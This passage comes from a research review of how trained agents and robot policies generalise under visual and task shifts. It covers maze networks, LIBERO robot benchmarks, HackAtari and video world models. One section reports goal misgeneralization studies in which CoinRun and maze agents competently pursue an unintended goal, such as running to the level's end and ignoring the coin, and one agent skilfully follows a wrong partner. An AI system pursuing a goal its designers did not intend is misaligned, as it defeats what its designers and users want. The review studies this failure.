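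The same thing could easily happen in the garden. The exit is the only green object in the plain maze, so a network trained there could learn to head for green. In the garden, it might then respond strongly to every hedge and walk into one. How strange an image looks overall may therefore matter less than whether it contains something the network has learned to respond to.

### How both results can hold

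Hein and colleagues multiplied an image's pixel values, which strengthens its pattern without changing it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues mostly changed the pattern and kept the pixel values within their normal range.

A single layer can respond weakly or strongly to an unfamiliar image, depending on the size of the image's features. Suppose the layer receives two features and responds only to the first. A training image with features (1, 0) produces a response of 1. An unfamiliar image with features (0.1, 1) produces a response of only 0.1, which the biases can easily outweigh. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's features by 50 raises its response to 5, which is stronger than the response to the training image.

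*Exactness at Inference* (2026) applies the claim that outputs grow without bound only to networks that predict unrestricted numbers and have no normalisation layers. It argues that a network that falls back on a constant answer can be more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an absurd one.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that some networks must fall back in this way. These networks receive a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row. They give the same prediction for every row that is different enough, so their accuracy on such rows is the share for which that prediction is correct. The proof makes the strong assumption that the network weights all the examples about equally when given such a row, which already rules out most ways the row could influence the prediction.

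If networks reverted completely to a constant output on unfamiliar images, that would support the view that findings do not hold outside the training environment, but for a different reason than missing training signal. Two networks that scored 95% and 90% on plain mazes would then give the same answers in the garden if they had the same training labels. Their responses would be predictable, but their earlier scores could not be used to rank them there.

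Findings are more likely to carry over when reversion is only partial. In the example above, the network still chose correctly with its features at half strength. The outcome depends on how much of the signal remains, which depends on how the network represents the new image. The results on shrinking features therefore fit best with the view that transfer depends on representation.

### A constant output in an agent

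Falling back on a default can be cautious only if the default action is cautious. Kang, Setlur and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network could classify an image or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0.

One type of network learned to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

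0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that falls back on these averages will abstain. An ordinary classifier has no such default, because it learns to predict the correct class and abstaining is never the correct class. On four datasets, the two types of network earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often and outperformed the classifiers by a growing margin, while the classifiers almost never abstained.

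Most agents cannot abstain. The imitating maze network would choose "right" until it hit a wall, then keep pushing against it. A robot policy trained with a squared penalty would tend towards the average movement in its training data. If half of those movements went 5 cm to the left and half 5 cm to the right, the average would be zero and the arm would stay still. If the average were 3 cm forward, the arm would keep moving forward, whatever was in front of it.

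Standing still may be harmless for a robot arm above an empty table, but it is dangerous for a car on a motorway. Even when doing nothing is safe, the robot has still failed at its task, so a low accident rate in a new environment would be weak evidence that its skills had carried over.

The Amidar agent that Witty and colleagues studied often stood still after small changes to the game, and it overestimated future reward. Both would be consistent with a fallback to average values, but Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation. Kang, Setlur and colleagues leave tasks with many successive decisions to future work, so their experiments do not show how often agents fall back in this way.

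### Matching the nearest training case

A network can also respond to an unfamiliar image as if it were a similar one from training. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models that generate video. The videos showed balls moving at constant speed, colliding or falling in a simple two-dimensional world. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest.

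For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model trained on three million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range. This was close to 0.010, the error of the measuring method. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the error was 0.427. Larger models and more training data did not reduce this error.

Some errors show what the models did instead of following the laws of motion. One model trained on fast balls moving in both directions. Given the opening frames of a slow ball, it could generate a video in which the ball reversed direction. Another model trained on red balls and blue squares. Given the opening frames of a red square, it could turn the square into a ball immediately afterwards, so it had matched the new object to training examples by colour rather than shape.

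Kang, Yue and colleagues tested pairs of attributes against each other in this way and found that the models consistently matched on colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last.

If maze networks had the same priorities, they would do badly in the garden. Redrawing the maze changes the colours but keeps the layout, so a network that matched mainly by colour would connect garden images with the wrong plain-maze images. A network that matched by layout would connect them correctly, and its score in the plain maze would be a good guide to its score in the garden. The tendency to follow the nearest training case therefore supports the view that transfer depends on representation, because the representation determines which case is nearest. The order of priorities may not apply to other networks, since it comes from video models trained on a few simple shapes.

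The models did better when only the combination of objects was new. In another test, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, and ten of the 70 possible combinations never appeared in training. With more training data, the share of physically implausible videos for those ten combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WAM*, report something similar in world action models, which learn to predict a robot's future camera images as well as its movements. They took two models trained only on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested them on scenes with changed backgrounds, lighting or camera positions. They inspected 30 predicted videos per model for each kind of change. In 70.6% of the 180 videos, the scene clearly drifted back towards the look of the training environment.

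Drifting back towards familiar images need not be harmful. Gamrian and Goldberg translated altered Breakout screens into the original style, and their agent could then play again. If a predicted video restored the old tablecloth but kept every object in its place, the robot could still choose the right movement. Wang and colleagues' audit measured whether the predictions stayed faithful to the altered scene, but does not show how often they also misplaced objects. One of the two models succeeded much less often in altered scenes than in the original ones, so it was not fully compensating for the changes.

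### Paired images of the same state

Wang and colleagues compared a network's codes for the same state in two appearances, as Srivastava and colleagues had proposed. They used 290 sets of three images. In each set, two images showed the same starting state under different visual conditions, and the third showed the end of the task in the original appearance.

One comparison of two encoders used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first encoder was DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The second came from a video generator and had learned to compress images so that a decoder could reconstruct them.

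| Measurement | DINOv3 | Video encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the same state in two appearances | 0.904 | 0.686 |
| Altered image closer to the same state than to the end of the task | 95.2% | 60.0% |

The second measurement is more informative, because an encoder that gave every image almost the same code would also score high on similarity. DINOv3 usually placed the altered image nearer the correct state, whereas the video encoder did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, the start and end of a task usually look quite different, so the test does not show whether either encoder could separate states that differ by a centimetre.

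A stable code isn't enough for good control. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict only DINOv3 features, it succeeded less often in altered scenes than one that predicted only the video encoder's codes. Predicting both worked best. They suggest that the video encoder keeps fine detail and motion that DINOv3 loses.

Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, also measured the direction in which a new appearance moves the features. They took 40 reference images from LIBERO and 1,200 images of the same states with changes in lighting, background, camera position or image noise. They passed these through nine image and video generators before training each generator to control a robot.

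For each pair, let d be the difference between the features of the altered image and those of the reference image. Let Pd be the part of d that lies along directions in which the 40 reference images differ from one another. The score is

1 − |Pd|² / |d|².

The score is 0 if the change of appearance moves the features only in ways that a change of scene could, and 1 if it moves them only in other ways. Suppose a network encodes each maze as two numbers, and only the first varies between plain mazes. A garden style that shifts the numbers by (3, 0) scores 0, because the policy cannot distinguish the new style from a new layout. A shift of (0, 3) scores 1, and a policy could learn to ignore it. A shift of (3, 4) scores 1 − 9/25, or 0.64.

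The generators' average scores ranged from 0.594 to 0.799, below the roughly 0.99 that a move in a random direction would score if the features contained 3,000 numbers. A random move would score that high because the 40 reference images differ in at most 39 directions. So even in the best generator, changes of appearance partly resembled changes of scene.

Generators with higher scores tended to produce robot policies that performed better in altered scenes. The correlation between the published averages is about 0.91, or 0.79 without the weakest generator, but only about 0.48 for changes of lighting alone. This is further evidence that transfer depends on representation. The score is measured before any robot training, so it could have failed to predict the results. But there were only nine generators, which differed in many ways besides this score, and all the tests were in simulation.

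Chun and colleagues found that robot training made the features of FLUX.2, the generator with the highest score, vary 13.4 times as much between reference scenes. The shift in features caused by a new appearance grew only about 2.7 times along the directions that separate scenes, and about 2.5 times outside them. Appearance therefore affected the features much less relative to the scene, even though the robot training had included no altered images.

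In Wan2.2, the generator with the lowest score, the variation between scenes became 4.4 times as large, while the effect of appearance along the same directions became 5.6 times as large. Training on a single appearance can therefore make a network either more or less sensitive to new ones, apparently depending on the representation it starts with. This is evidence that a trained network's responses to unseen appearances are not entirely due to chance.

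### Training policies on altered codes

If new appearances move an encoder's codes in predictable directions, researchers could train a policy on altered codes without using the new images. To test this idea, Zelezetsky and colleagues first trained an encoder in a simple platform game with one fixed appearance. The encoder turned each image into a code of 256 numbers, and ten directions accounted for more than 88% of the variation in these codes across training images.

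They then changed the background, added distracting objects or altered the player character's appearance, while keeping the state the same. The same ten directions accounted for 85% to 96% of the squared shift in the average code. The changes mostly moved codes along directions in which they had already varied during training, but further than training images usually did.

In the generators that Chun and colleagues studied, by contrast, most of the movement lay outside the familiar directions. The difference may arise because those generators had already learned from large and varied collections of images. When a small encoder is trained on one appearance, little in its training pushes it to represent appearance separately from the state, so a new background can produce a code that resembles an exaggerated version of some other state. Both studies fit the idea that this confusion is what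 harms the policy.

Zelezetsky and colleagues therefore added random noise to the codes during training, along the leading directions and in proportion to how much the training codes varied along each. In the platform game, this raised the reward under new appearances by up to 20%. Noise of about 0.9 standard deviations worked best. Agents trained with equal noise in every direction did worse than agents trained with none, so the benefit came from the choice of directions.

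In five Procgen games, the method also outperformed standard PPO and reduced the performance gap between training and test levels, though other methods did better in some games. The reported results use the best noise strength and schedule for each game, so the gains may look larger than they would be in a new environment.

These gains suggest that the policy matters as well as the encoder, since training on codes altered by noise helped agents handle appearances they had never seen. The method helped less when the researchers inverted all the colours or changed the background, distracting objects and character at once. These changes moved the codes in directions that had hardly varied in training, so the noise had not prepared the policy for them. The garden maze would probably be a change of this kind, since it redraws the walls, paths, walker and exit together.

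## What fails when the appearance changes: perception, control or goal

Suppose a maze network's score falls from 95% to 20% in the garden. This could be a failure of perception, where the encoder did not pick out the walker, the walls and the exit. It could be a failure of control, where the encoder picked them out correctly but the policy chose bad moves. Or it could be a failure of goal, where the network steered the walker efficiently to something other than the exit, such as a green hedge.

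Each failure could produce the same score but would mean something different for the original finding. If only perception failed, the network can still solve mazes, and a better encoder might restore its score. If the goal failed, the network's route-finding skill carried over to the garden, but the network used it to reach the wrong place.

### Telling the failures apart

Researchers can look for the part of an agent that failed by repairing one part and checking whether the score recovers. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent could play Breakout again once a second network had translated the altered screens back to their original appearance, so its control was intact. Researchers can also measure competence and choice separately. In a maze with two objects, the number of steps measures how competently the agent moves, and the object it reaches first shows which goal it was pursuing.

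In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) scored robot policies in a similar way. A policy earned one point for interacting with the right object, one for making the right kind of movement and one for completing the task. In each of four scenes, the policies learned one skill on one object and a different skill on another. In one scene, the demonstrations showed a carrot being rotated by 90 degrees and a banana being moved back by 5 cm. The researchers then asked the policies to apply each skill to the other object, such as rotating the banana.

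π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, scored 95.8% on the familiar pairings and 38.2% on the swapped ones. A policy that always chose the right object but never the right movement would score 33%, and this is roughly what happened. When π0.5 received an instruction to rotate the banana, it usually moved it back instead. A simple success rate would have hidden the fact that it still recognised the objects. The researchers tried each pairing only six times, but the pattern held in all four scenes.

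### Atari games with new colours or simpler rules

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested game-playing agents on HackAtari, which contains more than 200 variations of 33 Atari games. An earlier version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers alter a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs.

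Some variations recolour or hide objects. Others change the rules or the layout, usually to make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. A Kangaroo variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. A Space Invaders variation moves the player's shields by one to three pixels, a change people often fail to notice.

The variation of Pong tests for a specific shortcut. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle instead of the ball. In the altered game, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to play properly, but changing the opponent's behaviour is a better test.

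The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, using several learning methods, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. All of them lost a substantial part of their score on average when tested on variations of those games. In a comparison of 15 games with one variation each, IMPALA's score fell by more than half on 10 games, and the other methods did worse. But IMPALA had started from a very high score, and its average across a wider set of variations remained above that of expert human players.

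To check that the variations were not simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people to play the same 15 games. (They report 128 participants in the method and 134 in the results.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then the variation for 15 minutes each. From the original to the variation, scores rose sharply on 11 games and noticeably on two. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

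The human scores make it unlikely that the agents did worse in most of these games because the variations were harder. They are a less reliable measure of the gap between people and agents in zero-shot transfer, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents received no further training. The researchers also chose variations on which most agents did badly and people were likely to do well, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on a typical change.

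Agents that work from objects instead of raw pixels help to separate failures of perception from failures of control. Such an agent converts the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size, and its policy uses that list to choose actions. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most rule changes still caused large losses. The best agent, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

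The resistance to colour changes is partly built in, because an agent that receives the same list of objects will act the same way. This makes the remaining failures more informative. When the cars stop or the opponent freezes, a policy that relied on the old pattern of movement can fail even if the list of objects is perfectly accurate, and a better encoder would not fix it.

### People without familiar appearances

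People also do worse when a game looks unfamiliar. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, collects a key and opens a door. They redrew it in several ways but kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

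| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
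| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door with the original pictures, but only 42 of the 120 players did when the objects were plain blocks. In the hardest version, many players gave up, and many of those who finished said they could do so only by memorising the game.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler game. People needed about two minutes with new textures, up from about one, but the agent needed about four million actions to learn the game with either set of textures. It started from scratch each time, so it had no prior information about how ladders or enemies look.

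None of these people had learned the game in one appearance before playing it in another, so the experiment does not measure transfer as HackAtari does. It does show how much human skill at new games depends on pictures that resemble familiar things. A person who moved easily from the plain maze to the garden would be drawing on years of experience with hedges and gates, which a network trained only on plain mazes lacks. The human comparison is therefore a useful check on a game's difficulty, but it does not show that people can handle every change of appearance.

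### Robot policies, one change at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on the LIBERO tasks while changing seven features, one at a time. Most of the changes were large enough for a person to notice but left the task easy to understand. The camera, for example, could be up to twice as far away, move around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turn by 2 to 10 degrees.

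The table gives the success rates of four of the models:

| What changed | OpenVLA | WorldVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 79.1% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 43.7% | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Background textures | 34.8% | 17.1% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise and blur | 15.2% | 10.9% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 41.6% | 58.8% | 79.5% |
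| Object layout | 28.5% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 27.9% | 6.0% | 31.9% |
| Camera position | 0.8% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 56.4% |

The two weaker models failed under almost any change. The stronger models' performance dropped relatively little with new lighting or backgrounds, and much more when the robot's arm started in a different position or the camera moved. New lighting, backgrounds and camera positions change how a state looks, while a new starting pose or object layout changes the state itself.

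The ten models' ranking on the original tasks predicted their ranking on the altered ones fairly well. The correlation between the published success rates on the original tasks and those on the altered tasks, with all seven changes combined, is about 0.84. However, several of the ten are versions of the same model, and the original scores ranged widely, from 76.5% to 97.6%, which makes prediction easier.

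Fei and colleagues also combined pairs of changes, and OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent. For example, if one change cut success to 80% of its original level and another cut it to 70%, independent effects would leave 56%. A new environment like the garden changes many features at once, so tests of single changes probably understate the loss.

### Policies that repeat familiar movements

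A robot that always makes roughly the same movement can keep its score in front of a new background without a good representation of the scene. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test rewards this behaviour, because its tasks are the same as those in training except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see.

One study tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 after changing the objects' appearance, the starting positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. All three models had exceeded 90% on the standard tests, but their success rates fell to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place, while π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with altered positions, however,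 π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did. Changes to the surroundings affected the models to different degrees.

Individual trials suggest why moving an object lowered performance so much. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

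The robots made some use of their cameras, since success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. This helps to explain why new lighting did so little harm to models with a wrist camera, since the close-up view changes less than the view of the whole scene.

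Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into adding irrelevant objects, which made little difference to several models, and moving the target, which greatly reduced their success. Together with the results from *LIBERO-PRO*, this suggests that the policies used images partly to find the target and partly to trigger a movement towards its usual position. A high score with new backgrounds is therefore weaker evidence of good visual representation than it seems.

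Some of these failures look like failures of goal. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task instead. But reaching for a bottle of salad dressing that is no longer there is better described as repeating a movement than as pursuing the wrong goal, because a robot that was pursuing the salad dressing would search for it or stop.

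### Robot scores in 2026

Newer policies handle some of these changes much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy of the same name, built on Fast-WAM, and compares it with earlier policies. The paper reports the following success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

| What changed | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | X-VLA | ΔWAM | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
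| Lighting | 96.9% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 86.8% | 78.2% |
| Background textures | 94.6% | 88.9% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 53.7% |
| Image noise and blur | 89.7% | 92.7% | 62.7% | 96.4% | 37.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.6% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Object layout | 85.7% | 82.2% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 77.5% | 63.3% | 89.7% | 96.2% | 44.5% |
| Camera position | 75.4% | 75.8% | 23.4% | 60.9% | 16.4% |

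π0.5 lost nothing to new lighting and about two points to new backgrounds. Camera position remains hard for every policy in the table, with losses of at least 21 points. Object layout cost each of them at least 11. The robot's starting pose is a serious problem for some policies but not for others, and ΔWAM lost only two points when it changed.

This comparison also directly tests whether a high score on the original tasks predicts success elsewhere. Ten of the policies in *ΔWAM* scored between 96.7% and 98.6% on the original tasks, but between 51.5% and 87.8% across the altered ones. The original scores were too close together to predict which policies would do well on the altered tasks, unlike those of the ten models from 2025.

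Published scores for the same model can also differ. *ΔWAM* lists π0 twice, with earlier results and with results from a new run. Success with a moved camera was 13.8% in the earlier results and 61.0% in the new run, even though the new run scored slightly lower on the original tasks. Small differences between models in such tables are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

A second set of tests, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, applies the same seven changes to tasks for two-armed robots. Four of the six policies lost less than four points with either new lighting or a new background, but π0.5 fell from 78.4% to 49.6% under new lighting. No policy succeeded more than 46% of the time when the camera was moved. Changing the object layout lowered several policies' success rates less than it did in LIBERO-Plus, and ΔWAM lost only one point.

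Robustness in simulation does not guarantee robustness on a real robot. *ΔWAM* includes a real task in which a robot with dexterous hands moves ingredients, scored by how much of the task it completes. π0.5 scored 0.73 in standard conditions, 0.53 under red light, and 0.10 both under green light and with a new tabletop. Each figure comes from only three trials, but the losses were much larger than in the simulated LIBERO-Plus benchmark.

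### Whether a moved camera is a visual shift

Moving the camera counts as a visual shift, since the best movement in each state stays the same. But unlike a new tablecloth, a new camera position changes the relationship between where an object appears in the image and how the robot should move to reach it.

Suppose a policy has learned that 10 pixels in the image correspond to 1 cm on the table. If the camera moves to twice its usual distance, a cup 10 cm from the robot's hand appears 50 pixels away, and the policy moves the hand only 5 cm. It could still succeed by looking again and covering half the remaining distance each time. If the camera instead turns by 90 degrees, the hand moves at right angles to the correct direction, and each new correction takes it further from the cup, even if the policy recognises both the cup and the hand perfectly.

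If a robot fails at a task after its camera is moved, whether the failure is one of perception or control depends on what the encoder passes to the policy. An encoder that reports the cup's position relative to the robot's base has to account for the camera's new position, so an error in its output would be a failure of perception. If the encoder instead reports the cup's position in the image, its output could be correct, and the policy would have to adapt to the new camera position. Failing to adapt would be a failure of control.

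Tsagkas and colleagues provide evidence for the control explanation. Their policy, w²VLA, receives a map showing where the target appears in the image. For the LIBERO-Plus tests, they produced this map from the simulator's record of object positions, so the policy did not have to find the target. Changes to lighting, background and image noise each reduced its success rate by less than two points. When the camera moved, its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8%. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned a link between image locations and movements that holds only for the original camera position. The policy also received other visual features, which the new viewpoint may have disrupted, so control probably does not explain the whole failure.

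Some images do not contain enough information to solve the problem. A plain maze image rotated by 90 degrees looks like any other plain maze, so a network trained only on upright mazes could not tell that "up" in the picture now means "left" in the maze. By contrast, a robot's camera usually shows the table and part of the arm, so a policy could in principle work out where the camera is.

Policies can learn to cope with moved cameras if their training data varies enough. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, and its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the two weaknesses do not seem to have a common cause. A second camera also helps. After the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with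 10.4% for a version without the wrist camera.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes trained agents that kept their skills when the environment changed but appeared to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then tested the agent in levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

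The same happened in mazes, where an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Both agents had trained on a wide variety of generated levels and had become good at navigating new ones. That variety did not help, because the agent could not tell from any level whether the coin or the end of the level earned the reward. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often.

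Only the position of the coin looked new in the altered CoinRun levels, so a perfect encoder would not have fixed the problem. This limits the view that transfer depends on representation. If an encoder gave CoinRun levels the same code when they were drawn in a completely different visual style, the agent would run past the coin there too, because similar codes carry over whatever the policy has learned, including its mistakes.

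Two parts of the same agent can learn different goals. The agent in CoinRun had a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy kept moving right and went through it all 114 times the agent reached it, even though the critic's estimates favoured staying at the wall.

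Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish wrong goals from lost skills. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes:

p_agent(path) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal), summed over possible goals

p_device(path) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule), summed over possible rules for choosing moves.

If the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first formula, the agent has the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of more than 99.99% that an agent that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The method requires a list of possible goals and their probabilities, so it would be difficult to apply to a robot in a kitchen.

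*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow an expert that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's images upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing reward.

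The upside-down images, a visual shift, caused a loss of capability. The new partner looked familiar but revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. The second outcome was worse for reward, since an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. So a network that remains competent in a new environment is not necessarily safer than one that breaks down.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if it could learn the task with little further training compared with learning from scratch. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent would fail this test because it was slow to learn the altered games, even though it could still play. Slow retraining can therefore result from a failure of perception even when the skill is intact.

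### Colour, shape and the random seed

In CoinRun, the agent had to choose between an object and a location. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour instead of shape. Neither choice is obviously correct, because nothing in training showed which feature of the yellow line mattered.

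In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the cause by training more than 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. They recorded which object each agent reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needed about four steps to reach an object and a random agent about 96, so they could easily tell a changed preference from a lost skill.

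They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most chose the gem, as before. But when the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents also lost part of their ability to navigate.

The way the images store colour probably explains this. Each image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. On a black background, an agent that finds the yellow line through the green channel receives the same signal from a green line. An agent that uses the red channel receives no signal from the green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. The agents' apparent preference for colour or shape therefore depended largely on which channel they used, which varied with the random seed.

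This explanation is incomplete. In another test with black backgrounds, agents' preferences between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

These results extend the work of D'Amour and colleagues from accuracy to goals, because agents that are equally good at the training task can pursue different objects in a new one. But each agent's behaviour was not random from one maze to the next, and the researchers could explain it once they knew which channel the agent used.

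### Predictable preferences between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent such preferences are. They trained 108 agents in generated mazes, each to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained on a second object. They tested every agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had shapes or a colour that no agent had trained on.

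If an agent's choices are consistent, a single score for each object should be enough to predict them. Brown and Young used the formula

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A)).

For example, if three objects have scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 82% of the time, and the first over the third 92% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

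Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not rewarded the agents for ranking these objects consistently.

The rankings also reflected what the agents had learned. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had a particularly strong influence. Agents that trained on two objects in turn often continued to value features of the first, even if the second did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features.

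These patterns were regular enough to predict from an agent's training history. Brown and Young built a simple model that used the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents, including some that had trained with irrelevant objects present. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to have had only a modest effect overall.

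The importance of shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, and it contrasts with the video models described earlier, which matched objects by colour first. These studies used different networks, objects and colours, so we cannot assume that networks will always favour shape or always favour colour. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning method. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much chance affected its preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that this effect could be considerable.

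A ranking of the agents' preferences based on some pairs of objects predicted their choices between other pairs well. This consistency counts against the claim that a network's responses outside its training distribution are arbitrary. However, the finding covers only part of the change from the plain maze to the garden. The new objects appeared in the same style of maze, so the agents could still recognise the walls and find their way.

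An agent can also behave consistently without having learned the intended goal. A designer who wants an agent to collect red things might reward it for reaching a red cross. If the agent then reliably chooses a blue cross over a red ring, it is behaving consistently and competently but collecting the wrong objects. Its perfect score on held-out mazes with red crosses would not have revealed the problem to the designer.

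## Whether broad training produces transfer or only covers more cases

Many of the agents described so far learned in a single visual style. Networks trained on more varied data often succeed in places that look new to a person, and researchers have two explanations for this. One is transfer, in which varied training teaches a network to ignore appearance in general, so it can handle styles unlike any it has seen. The other is coverage, in which the training data already contains cases like the test case, so the place isn't really new to the network.

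If varied training produces transfer, a network trained on many styles, none of them like a garden, should still do well in the garden maze. If it only adds coverage, the network would need to have trained on gardens or something close to them to do well there.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how the number of training levels affects an agent's success on new ones. Agents trained for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, or on an unlimited supply, and then played new levels from the same generator. The table gives the share of levels completed by agents with a small network and by agents with a deeper one.

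| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks completed almost every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to nearly close the gap, and the smaller one about 16,000.

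A separate maze game required even more variety. The agent had to find the exit of a random maze while seeing only the nearby squares. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap disappeared with about 128,000 training mazes.

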